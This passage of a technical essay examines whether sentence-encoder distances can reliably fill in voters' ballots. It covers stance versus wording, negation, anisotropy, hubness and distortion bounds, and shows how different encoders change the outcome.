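The preference part of the margin is 0.28 × (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.157 in favour of the statement the writer would sign. The nuisance part is 0.96 × (0.768 − 0.96) = −0.184. The sum is about −0.03, so the near-copy is closer even though it takes the exact opposite stance.

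The less of an embedding encodes stance, the less a reversal of stance can change it. If the preference subspace holds a share f of the anchor's squared length, reversing that part and keeping everything else gives a cosine of 1 − 2f between the original and reversed embeddings. In the example, f is 0.078 and the cosine is 0.84. If stance accounted for a tenth of the squared length, a text and its opposite would still have a cosine of 0.8.

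Blair and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real opinion and two rewrites of it. The original writer says that something "should be legal" and that religion has "no place in politics" if people want to be free. The first rewrite reverses this position by changing only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The second agrees with the original, calling for secular legislation free of religious influence, but uses different words. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gives the reversed version a cosine of 0.87 with the original and the agreeing version 0.82. If distance is one minus cosine, the reversed version is 0.13 from the original and the agreeing version is 0.18, or 38% farther. The agreeing version drops the explicit demand for legality, but few people who wrote the original would choose the reversed version over it.

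### How well distance predicts real votes

The preference subspace is not visible, so the split alone cannot show how often the nuisance part wins. Blair and colleagues therefore compared embedding distances with the votes and ratings of people who had also written texts. They used 11 datasets:

- three surveys from the research on generative social choice, two about abortion and one about personalised chatbots
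- three discussions on Remesh, a platform where participants answer an open question and then vote on one another's answers
- five Polis conversations, on subjects from Seattle's minimum wage to Brexit.

Together they contain 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements.

On the Remesh and Polis data, where people vote to agree or disagree, the researchers sorted the statements into fifths by their cosine similarity to the participant's own text. With each of four encoders, approval rose steadily from the farthest fifth to the nearest, by a total of 15 to 20 percentage points. Distance therefore helps predict what people will approve. For example, suppose a participant approves of 70% of the nearest fifth and 52% of the farthest. If we draw one statement at random from each and the participant approves of only one of them, it is the nearer one about 68% of the time. This percentage should be lower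 for statements that differ less in distance.

The main test uses such pairwise comparisons. Each triplet consists of an anchor text, a statement that its writer rated higher and one that the writer rated lower. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the higher-rated statement is nearer to the anchor, and guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the 11 datasets, sentence-T5-XL reaches 65.2%, the best result in the study for an encoder without retraining. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 reaches 57.8%. A ballot ranking five statements contains ten pairs. On average, a random ballot would have five pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 4.2 for one based on all-mpnet-base-v2 and 3.5 for one based on sentence-T5-XL.

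The 1.46 million triplets are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Bowling Green supplies 93% of them and one participant who voted on many statements can supply thousands. Averaging over datasets stops Bowling Green from dominating, but it gives great weight to tiny groups. Accuracy is measured on participants set aside for testing, and four of the five Polis conversations have only 19 such people between them. When Blair and colleagues instead weighted each of the 442 test participants equally, sentence-T5-XL scored 65.6%, so the overall figure does not depend on this choice. But that figure hides large differences between topics, with the same encoder scoring 81.1% in one abortion survey and 55.5% in the conversation on Canadian electoral reform.

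Participants in the surveys also rated statements from 0 to 6, so embedding similarity can be compared with the strength of their opinions. For each rating, the researchers averaged the embeddings of everything the participant had written, except the explanation of that rating, and measured the average's cosine similarity to the statement's embedding. The rank correlation between similarity and rating, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.436 and 0.415 in the abortion surveys and 0.254 in the chatbot survey. Similarity accounts for about 19%, 17% and 6% of the variation in the ranks. These results are for sentence-T5-XL before any retraining, and the participants had written more than most voters would.

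Some of this agreement may not reflect individual opinions. If most people like a moderate statement and its embedding is near most people's texts, that statement raises both triplet accuracy and the correlation. A distance that ignored who was voting could therefore beat chance. Such a distance might be useful for choosing one winner, since the group wants a widely liked statement, but beating chance would not show that the encoder had placed each voter correctly.

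### When wording and stance conflict

People on the same side of a debate often use the same words, so ordinary votes can't show whether an encoder responds to their position or their wording. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) describes a debate about trade unions in which 60% of the claims on one side contained the phrase "collective bargaining" and none on the other side did. Measures based on words alone separated the sides relatively well on topics like that, but on many others they did worse than the paper's own opinion measure because the texts for and against were very similar.

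Blair and colleagues used hard triplets to separate stance from wording. They had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each of 875 anchor texts by real participants in two ways. One version reverses the stance and keeps nearly all the words, and the other keeps the stance and changes as many words as possible. In 2,000 other opinions that GPT-4o rewrote under the same instructions, the reversed versions shared on average 70% of their vocabulary with the original, and the agreeing versions shared 12%. Accuracy here means placing the agreeing version nearer to the anchor than the reversed version.

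| Encoder | Accuracy on real votes | Accuracy on hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

An encoder that ignored both stance and wording would put the contradiction nearer in about 50% of cases. BGE-large-en-v1.5 does so in 94%, so reversing a ballot based on its distances would make the ballot more accurate.

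Blair and colleagues expect that comments in natural data will rarely copy an opponent's wording and reverse the meaning. But accuracy is worryingly low even on real votes, where three of the four encoders are within about 10 points of chance. There is also some evidence that wording distorts the distances on real votes. The researchers asked GPT-4o to classify the causes of 913 errors made by an encoder they had already retrained to rely less on wording. It attributed 61% of them to surface similarity, though a language model's classification is weak evidence of what caused an error.

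How rare hard triplets are also depends on what is being voted on. People on an open platform write their comments independently, but an assembly voting on amendments to a single draft chooses between versions that differ by a clause, a number or the word "not", and voters care about that difference. An opinion written in a resident's own words is then about equally far from all the drafts in wording, so the encoder has to order them by a small difference in content. A phrase that the resident happens to share with one draft could decide the order.

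The hard triplets show that a large difference in wording can outweigh a complete reversal of stance, and that in three of these encoders it usually does. Blair and colleagues go further, arguing that the drop suggests the signal on real votes comes almost entirely from nuisance that happens to go with preference. That conclusion does not follow from the table. In the three-number example above, the encoder has a real preference signal of 0.157, but it fails the hard triplet because the rewording has a larger effect, 0.184. On an ordinary ballot, strangers have written both statements, neither copies the voter's text, and the nuisance part may be close to zero on average. The same signal would then often be enough to put the preferred statement first. The encoder could therefore fail every hard triplet and still succeed on real votes because it captures stance.

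### Negation and antonyms

Other researchers have found the same weakness with single sentences. Introne (2022), in *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, reports that the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 gives "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine similarity of 0.9. Using the same encoder, Truong and colleagues found that "Global warming is real" has a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real." *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) reports that encoders tend to place a sentence closer to a version containing an antonym than to a paraphrase. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences about grant funding raises the cosine between their embeddings from the SONAR encoder from 0.96 to 0.98.

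Negation also causes errors in search results. The NevIR benchmark has pairs of questions that differ by a negation, each with its own matching document. An encoder passes a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Truong and colleagues report 8.1% for all-mpnet-base-v2. We would expect a score this far below chance from an encoder whose embeddings barely reflect the negation, because it would rank the same document first for both questions and get one of them wrong.

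The SemAntoNeg benchmark (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) tests negations and antonyms together. An encoder must pick the true paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates that add or remove a negation and swap in antonyms. For example, "not cold" can paraphrase "warm", but "not warm" cannot. Cao measured an accuracy of 31.3% for all-mpnet-base-v2, slightly below the 33.3% expected by chance. More recent encoders did much better, with 64.7% for BGE-large-en-v1.5 and 81.8% for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which is built on a large language model.

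BGE-large-en-v1.5 therefore detects many reversals of meaning, even though it passes only 6.3% of the hard triplets. A likely reason for the gap is that the three candidates in SemAntoNeg have similar wording, so their nuisance parts nearly cancel and a small difference in meaning determines which candidate is closest. In a hard triplet, the nuisance parts differ greatly. A good score on a negation benchmark is thus no evidence that an encoder will rank texts correctly when similar wording is misleading.

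A high score on SemAntoNeg also doesn't show that an encoder will predict votes. The model gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct scores far higher than all-mpnet-base-v2 on SemAntoNeg, at 55.0%, but lower on the real votes in the study by Blair and colleagues (53.8% against 57.8%).

One explanation for these failures is that the information is in the embedding but has little effect on the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text side of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For embeddings of length one, cosine distance is half the square of straight-line distance, so a shift of 0.31 produces a cosine distance of only about 0.05. Encoders for opinions may differ from those for captions, but the same relation between the two distances holds.

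### Stance is not the whole of preference

Some developers use separate embeddings to measure relatedness and agreement. *BaIT* (2022), a system for judging whether an article supports its headline, uses similarity embeddings to find the sentences that bear on the headline, even if they contradict it. It then decides whether those sentences agree with the headline using embeddings from a second encoder, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another.

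In 2024, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil trained an encoder to keep opposing views apart, such as loving and hating pineapple on pizza, the example in their title. In the tests by Blair and colleagues, this encoder scored 58.5% on real votes, hardly better than all-mpnet-base-v2, and 36.4% on the chatbot survey, worse than guessing. That survey is about how a chatbot should adapt to its users, and the responses may contain few of the "for" and "against" positions that the encoder learned to separate.

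Even a clear dispute usually involves several questions, and opponents can agree on some of them. Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, compare two people who argue about a ban on hunting. One supports hunting for food and the other opposes it, but both reject trophy hunting and both care about sustainability. Plenz and colleagues record each person's stance on each of these points as +1, 0 or −1. Both people might sign a proposal to ban trophy hunting alone. An encoder that placed them far apart because they disagree about the wider ban would still need to place both near that proposal.

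### Newer encoders and a test with known distances

The four encoders in the hard-triplet test all date from 2023 or earlier, and training methods have changed since. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes methods in which a language model writes contradictions of a text and the encoder learns to place them far from it. Random sampling almost never supplies such negatives. The result for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct suggests that recent encoders can handle negation fairly well. Progress is less clear on votes, where Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, reaches 60.5% on the data of Blair and colleagues, about the same as e5-large-v2.

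A September 2026 test also gives little reason for confidence, though it concerns quantities rather than opinions. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) gave 24 encoders phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters" and checked whether embedding distance correctly showed which of two measurements was closer to a third. It did so 68% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%, and the best encoder reached 75%. In the Qwen3-Embedding family, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Two typical encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because of the shared decimal. Giving some embedding dimensions more weight than others helped only a little.

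Many proposals contain numbers, such as a speed limit, a budget or an age. On such questions, a person's disagreement with each option is quite likely to behave like distance on a line, as the theorem assumes. A resident who wants a limit of 25 km/h would probably prefer 30 to 45. An encoder that relies on shared digits may place 25 closer to 45 than to 30, because both contain a 5, and so fail where the metric model is most plausible.

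### Comparing distances between people

All the triplet accuracies above come from comparing two distances from the same participant's text. Social cost adds distances from different participants, so even perfect triplet accuracy would not make the total reliable.

Suppose three residents choose between statements A and B.

| Resident | Cost of A | Cost of B | Embedding distance to A | Embedding distance to B |
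|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The embedding orders the statements correctly for every resident, and both the costs and the embedding distances satisfy the four-point inequality. Yet A is the better choice by cost, and B is the better choice by embedding distance. Resident 1's strong preference appears as a difference of 0.02 in embedding distance, while the others' mild preferences appear as differences of 0.10. This could happen if resident 1 wrote a long text on many subjects, which put it at a similar distance from every statement.

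Blair and colleagues tested only rankings within each participant, and they note that the sizes of the distances are difficult to check directly because nobody observes utility. The correlations with ratings pool ratings from different people, but they use only the order of the similarities, so they cannot show whether a distance of 0.3 is twice as bad as one of 0.15. Pooling the ratings also requires assuming that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another, which is the assumption about a common unit that the distances were supposed to meet.

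## Anisotropy and nearly equal distances

An encoder can give almost every pair of texts a high cosine similarity, even when the texts are unrelated. This property, called anisotropy, means that the embeddings point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity of random pairs, which is 0 for evenly spread embeddings and approaches 1 as their directions become more alike.

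In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that embeddings of single words occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer of three language models. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between two random words averaged roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split each cosine into the contributions of the separate dimensions and found that one to five dimensions often dominate. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. They also pointed out that a high average can be harmless, because a dimension with a large but constant value raises every cosine while the other dimensions still determine which pairs are most similar. A dimension that varies widely around zero barely raises the average but can determine which pairs count as similar.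 They found this problem in language models too. When they removed one dimension from a late layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

Most encoders that people use to compare texts have no dominant dimension, though some have a high average. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 models on sentences from seven datasets, including these five.

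| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |

The last two are language models not trained to compare texts. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower average cosine than E5-large but a far more dominant dimension, so the average cosine alone cannot show whether an encoder's rankings are unreliable.

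In encoders like E5-large, the average cosine is high because all embeddings share a common vector. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that this mean vector hardly changes with the language or the prompt. Its length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85 in the five models they compared most closely. When embeddings have length one, the square of this length is the average cosine of random pairs, so that average ranged from 0.04 to 0.72.

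### When a shared offset is harmless

Suppose that every embedding has length one and is the sum of a common vector m and a remainder at right angles to m. By Pythagoras, all the remainders then have the same length. If s is the cosine between two embeddings and t the cosine between their remainders,

1 − s = (1 − |m|²) × (1 − t).

The offset therefore multiplies every cosine distance by the same constant. If |m|² is 0.7 and a voter's remainder has a cosine of 0.8 with statement A's remainder and 0.2 with statement B's, the cosine distances are 0.2 and 0.8 without the offset, and 0.06 and 0.24 with it. B is four times as far away as A in both cases. The offset multiplies every chord distance by the square root of the constant, so the ballots, the best statement and the ratios between social costs stay the same under both cosine and chord distance. The ballots also stay the same under angular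 distance, but the ratio of B's distance to A's falls slightly, from 2.13 to 2.03.

A cosine threshold chosen for one encoder does not carry over to another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But 17.5% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8 with all-mpnet-base-v2, compared with 84.5% with gte-base. A report that a winning statement has "an average similarity of 0.8" to the participants' opinions therefore means little without the encoder's usual range.

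The offset can change rankings when the remainders differ in length. In the following embeddings, the first number is the offset, the second is the position on closing the street, and the third is something unrelated.

- A resident who mildly favours closure is at (2, 1, 0).
- A statement that strongly demands closure is at (2, 4, 0).
- A bland statement that takes no position is at (2, 0, 0.5).

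Adding the offset lowers the resident's cosine with the demand for closure from 1 to 0.80 and raises the cosine with the bland statement from 0 to 0.87, so the bland statement now ranks first. A resident at (2, −1, 0), who mildly opposes closure, also has a cosine of 0.87 with the bland statement and only 0.80 with a strong statement against closure at (2, −4, 0). The bland statement has little content of its own, so after scaling to length one it consists almost entirely of the shared offset.

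### Nearly equal distances

Anisotropy is easy to confuse with concentration, the tendency of distances in a high-dimensional space to become almost equal. Concentration can occur without a shared offset. The cosine between two random directions is a sum of many small positive and negative products that mostly cancel. In d dimensions, the cosine typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.04 in 768.

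Text embeddings spread their variation less evenly across dimensions than random directions do. By one of Parupudi's measures, all-mpnet-base uses the equivalent of about 170 of its 768 dimensions. If its embeddings were roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of the cosine distances between unrelated texts would lie between 0.91 and 1.06, and the largest of these is only 17% above the smallest.

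In a vote, the texts are about one subject, so the distances are shorter, but they may still fall in a narrow range. For example, all cosine similarities between voters and candidates might lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Distance | At cosine 0.9 | At cosine 0.7 | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Chord | 0.447 | 0.775 | 1.73 |
| Angular | 25.8° | 45.6° | 1.76 |

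Because the distances lie in a limited range, no candidate's total distance from the voters can then be more than 3 times the best candidate's by cosine distance, or 1.73 times by chord distance. Plurality Veto guarantees a factor of 9 for cosine distance and 3 for chord distance. Both guarantees hold here, but they exclude no candidate, so a statement chosen at random or by reversing all the ballots would also satisfy them.

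The factor of 3 can exclude candidates only if some chord distances are more than three times as long as others, which means their cosine distances differ by a factor of more than 9. If the closest statement to any voter has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the farthest must have a cosine similarity below 0.1, which would be unusual for texts on one subject embedded with an encoder like E5-large.

Removing a shared offset m doesn't help. If |m|² is 0.7, removing m turns cosines of 0.7 and 0.9 into 0 and 0.67. The cosines are further apart, but the cosine distances change from 0.3 and 0.1 to 1 and 0.33, so their ratio is still 3.

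The organisers could instead stretch the scale so that a cosine of 0.9 becomes a distance of 0 and a cosine of 0.7 becomes a distance of 1. Distances could then differ by any factor, but they might no longer satisfy the four-point inequality. For example, a voter and a statement can have a cosine of 0.7 even when all three steps of the detour between them have a cosine of 0.9. The direct distance is then 1, while the three steps of the detour add up to 0.

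Tacheny proposes a more careful kind of stretching that fits an increasing function to rated pairs and uses it to predict human similarity ratings from each encoder's cosines. With e5-base, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a rating of only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This keeps the simulated ballots the same but can change which statement is best, as switching from cosine to chord distance can. The fitting also doesn't guarantee that the resulting costs satisfy the four-point inequality, and the ratings measure similarity of meaning, not agreement.

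### Statements that are near everyone

When all distances are nearly equal, a slight advantage is enough to make one text the nearest neighbour of many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) named this effect hubness in *Hubs in Space* and measured it by counting how often each point in a dataset is among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, so if a few points (the hubs) have very high counts, many others (the antihubs) must have counts near zero.

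They drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and measured the skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few points get much higher counts than the rest. With Euclidean distance and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100. Points near the centre of the data become hubs because they are slightly closer to all the other points. In 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions, but less steeply than in the random data.

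Cosine distance was an exception, producing no marked hubs among the normally distributed points. Scaling these points to length one puts them all at the same distance from their centre, so none is more likely than the others to become a hub. The same is true of text embeddings only if they all contain the same amount of the offset. Otherwise, the texts with the most offset, such as the bland statement, are closest to the centre.

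Nielsen and Hansen (2023) looked for hubs in the embeddings of real texts in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*. For four widely used encoders, the skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages, but only about 1.9 on news articles. The high figures may be partly an artefact of the 268 blank messages in 20 Newsgroups. Ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 texts, while 252 were not among any text's ten nearest. Blank messages presumably have identical embeddings, so the software may have listed the same ten as neighbours of all the others. The news articles are probably a better guide to a vote without many duplicates, and their skewness is close to that of random points in 20 dimensions.

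Even moderate hubness matters when software fills in the ballots, because a statement then gets one first place from each anchor text that has it as its nearest neighbour. Under Plurality Veto, a hub therefore starts with many points, and an antihub with no first places cannot win.

Hubs also have an advantage when organisers add up cosine distances, because the candidate with the lowest total is the one closest in direction to the sum of the voters' embeddings. If the voters disagree, their remainders partly cancel in this sum, but the offset does not. In the example with the bland statement, the sum of the two residents' embeddings points exactly along the offset, so the bland statement has the lowest total, even though it may be a text that neither resident wants to sign.

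A statement may be near everyone's text because it expresses what they have in common, and a correction for hubness would then penalise real common ground. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tried to reduce hubness and have paid little attention to whether it is always a nuisance. As a simple check, organisers could rank the statements by their distance from texts on unrelated subjects, such as recipes or football reports. If the statement that leads the simulated vote about the street is also the closest to the recipes, its lead probably has little to do with the residents' opinions.

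### Centring, whitening and removing components

Several corrections are meant to spread embeddings more evenly. The mildest is centring, which subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding. Every embedding moves by the same amount, so the straight-line distances between them stay the same. Rankings can change if the organisers then rescale the results to length one or compare them by cosine. In the example with the bland statement, subtracting the offset (2, 0, 0) restores the resident's preference for the demand for closure. No ranking changes if the offset is of the harmless kind, where all the remainders have the same length.

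Ren and colleagues tested a method similar to centring. It removes each embedding's component along the average direction and rescales the rest to length one. The method clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened it for none. They had added models with large offsets after noticing that these benefited most, so the proportion would probably be lower for encoders in general. The improvements were also small. In a closer comparison of five models, the average score on a broad set of tasks changed by −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. This suggests that the offset in current encoders is mostly of the harmless kind, at least for those tasks.

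A stronger correction removes the leading principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Its effect depends on the encoder. Parupudi removed ten components from nine models with dominant dimensions, and the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In the ten models without dominant dimensions, removing the leading components lowered the correlation by 0.014 on average, apparently because those directions carried useful information.

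Replacing cosine with another distance formula similarly helps most in models with dominant dimensions. The best alternative improved the correlation by 0.055 in those models and by 0.001 in the others. Manhattan distance, one alternative, adds up the absolute differences between entries. It gives less weight to a single extreme dimension than cosine does, and it obeys the triangle inequality.

Whitening goes further and rescales the principal components until the embeddings vary equally along all of them. This magnifies directions in which texts hardly differ, including those that contain mostly noise. Whitening lowered the scores of all five models that Ren and colleagues tested, by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points. Timkey and van Schijndel had better results with standardisation, a simpler operation that subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation. It brought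 cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity, but they used it on language models with dominant dimensions.

Nielsen and Hansen tried to reduce hubness directly. One of their methods replaces the distance between two texts with the probability that they are each other's nearest neighbours. Combining this method with a reshaping of each dimension reduced a classifier's error on 20 Newsgroups by 7% to 9% for the four widely used encoders, but hardly changed the error on the news articles, where hubness was low. The method is awkward for a vote because the distance between a voter and a statement depends on which other texts are in the collection. It also doesn't guarantee that the new distances obey the four-point inequality.

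These experiments used classification, search and similarity ratings, but votes raise a further difficulty. If half of the statements call for closing the street and half oppose it, the leading component may be the disagreement itself, and removing it would delete what the vote is about. An average of the submitted texts can also be manipulated, because a campaign that submits a hundred copies of one statement shifts the average and therefore everyone else's rankings. Estimating the average and the components from an outside collection, as Ren and colleagues did with Wikipedia, avoids both problems.

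The theorem gives no help in choosing among centring, component removal and whitening, because chord distance obeys the triangle inequality after any of them.

### Voters with a clear favourite

Gkatzelis and colleagues call voters α-decisive if their favourite is at most α times as far away as any other candidate, the condition that lowers the factor from 3 to 2 + α. They also proved that, for an even number m of candidates, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than

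2 + α − 2(1 − α)/m.

With fifty statements and α = 0, this is 1.96, so the factor of 2 can hardly be improved. With two candidates, the formula gives 1 + 2α, which majority rule achieves.

Nearly equal distances remove most of this gain. If a voter's anchor text has a cosine of 0.85 with the nearest statement and 0.84 with the next, the chord distances are 0.548 and 0.566, so α is at least 0.97 and the factor is at least 2.97. A single such voter is enough to raise the factor this high, because the condition must hold for every voter. Two paraphrases on the same ballot will produce such a voter whenever either of them is someone's favourite.

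When all cosines lie between 0.7 and 0.9, the bound is uninformative even in the most favourable arrangement. If every voter has a cosine of 0.9 with one statement and 0.7 with all the others, α is 0.58 by chord distance and the bound is 2.58. But the range of cosines already ensures that no statement's total distance from the voters is more than 1.73 times that of the best statement.

When every participant's own statement is on the ballot, α is 0 and the factor of 2 holds however close together the other distances are. But the bound is uninformative if the cosines between different people's statements lie between 0.7 and 0.9. With n participants, each statement's total chord distance is then the sum of n − 1 distances between 0.447 and 0.775, so no total is more than 1.73 times another, and any winner would satisfy the bound.

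People may be far more decisive than they appear from their embeddings. In the vote on weekend closure, the residents' real costs were 1 for the closure and 9 for its rejection, so α is 1/9. Majority rule then guarantees a factor of 1.22 if the residents vote themselves and their costs are distances. The encoder put the closure at a cosine distance of 0.3 from every resident and its rejection at 0.2. By chord distance, α is 0.82 and the guaranteed factor for the simulated vote is 2.63, and that vote elects the wrong statement.

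## How the choice of encoder and of voters' texts changes the outcome

The organisers have to choose an encoder and decide which text represents each voter before software can fill in any ballots. Either choice can change the winner. The organisers can't use the distortion theorem to make these choices, because its bound applies separately to each set of distances.

### Twenty-five encoders on the same votes

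Blair and colleagues ran 25 existing encoders on their 11 datasets of votes and ratings. Average triplet accuracy ranged from 52.7% for Stella-en-1.5B to 65.2% for sentence-T5-XL. The table gives the percentages for five encoders on five of the datasets.

| Encoder | Average of 11 | Abortion survey | Chatbot survey | Right to assemble | Bowling Green | Canadian reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
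| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 62.9 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Voyage-4-large | 60.5 | 69.9 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 58.3 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Stella-en-1.5B | 52.7 | 43.5 | 65.3 | 54.0 | 49.1 | 57.0 |

The ranking of encoders changes from dataset to dataset. Sentence-T5-XL is the best of the 25 on only three datasets and ties for first on a fourth, while six other encoders lead on the remaining seven. Stella-en-1.5B comes second on the chatbot survey but does worse than guessing on the abortion survey. Some of this variation is probably chance, since only six people supplied the test data for the Canadian conversation. The choice of encoder also matters more on some topics than on others. All but two encoders score between 55.1% and 58.3% on Bowling Green, whereas scores on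 the abortion survey range from 43.5% to 81.1%.

Within a family of encoders, larger models score higher. The three sizes of Sentence-T5 score 59.9%, 62.5% and 65.2%, and the Voyage-4 and OpenAI models follow the same pattern. Across families, neither size nor age reliably predicts the score. Sentence-T5-XL, from a 2022 paper, beats OpenAI's model from 2024 and Voyage's from 2026. Paraphrase-MiniLM, a very small encoder, scores 58.3% and beats two models with about 1.5 billion parameters.

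Organisers might instead consult MTEB, the leaderboard on which developers usually compare encoders. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) lists the MTEB averages of eight encoders that Blair and colleagues also tested. The rank correlation between those averages and the encoders' accuracy in predicting votes is about −0.1. For instance, BGE-large-en-v1.5 scores much higher than Sentence-T5-large on MTEB (64.2 against 57.1) but predicts votes less accurately (59.2% against 62.5%). Eight encoders are too few for a firm estimate, but these results give no reason to expect the leader on MTEB to predict votes best. Rankings also vary between tasks within such benchmarks. In *MTEB-BR* (2026), a version for Brazilian Portuguese, different search tasks rank 93 encoders in much the same order, while the rankings from clustering tasks agree least with those from other tasks.

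Leaderboard rank was a better guide to how well encoders match experts' judgments of similarity. For *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had six experts arrange Danish policy statements on a canvas, 20 at a time, placing similar ones close together. They checked how often each of 32 encoders matched an expert's judgment of which of two statements was closer to a third. The rank correlation between the encoders' results on this task and on the Danish part of a multilingual MTEB was 0.62. This task is closer than voting to what leaderboards measure, which may explain the higher correlation. Even so, the best encoder on this task was only 14th on the leaderboard. It scored 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the best encoders scored 0.18 to 0.27 below the experts' agreement with one another.

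Rystrøm and colleagues also noticed that some simple encoders trained to judge similarity did better than their leaderboard ranks implied, while OpenAI's newer models did worse. Similarly, NLI-mpnet scores 59.9% on votes, against 57.8% for all-mpnet-base. Both start from the same language model, but NLI-mpnet was trained on sentences that imply or contradict each other. An encoder's training data may therefore matter more than its age, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

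### How far encoders agree with one another

Two equally accurate encoders can still give different results for many texts. Rystrøm and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of encoders ranged from 0.9 to −0.4 on the same scale. At −0.4, two encoders put only 30% of the comparisons in the same order, less than the 50% expected by chance.

*Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) introduced a way to compare encoders without human judgments. The method lists a text's nearest neighbours under each encoder and measures how much the lists overlap. The lists can differ because encoders respond to different features. For example, an encoder that only counts words gives "Cyclists should give way to drivers" and "Drivers should give way to cyclists" the same embedding, while one that uses word order gives them different embeddings.

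Caspari and colleagues compared 19 encoders in this way on five collections of documents. They measured overlap as the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For most pairs of encoders, the overlap between the lists of the ten nearest texts was below 0.5, which means they shared fewer than seven texts. In a collection of 171,000 documents, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the encoder most similar to it had an overlap of 0.18, or about three texts in ten. Yet the two encoders' embeddings looked highly similar on a measure that compares all the texts at once.

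Agreement is higher for the single nearest text, which gets first place on a simulated ballot. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) reports that pairs of encoders trained with the usual contrastive loss agree on the nearest neighbor of roughly 70% to 80% of texts. At that rate, switching encoders in a vote with 100 participants would change the first choice on about 20 to 30 ballots. Agreement could be lower for statements on a single subject, which are harder to tell apart, or higher for a short ballot.

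### Equally accurate encoders with different winners

Suppose five residents choose between statements A and B, and software fills in their ballots from chord distances. Three residents really prefer A and two prefer B.

| Resident | Really prefers | Encoder 1: distance to A | Encoder 1: distance to B | Encoder 2: distance to A | Encoder 2: distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
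| 2 | A | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 4 | B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Total | | 2.95 | 3.20 | 3.35 | 3.15 |

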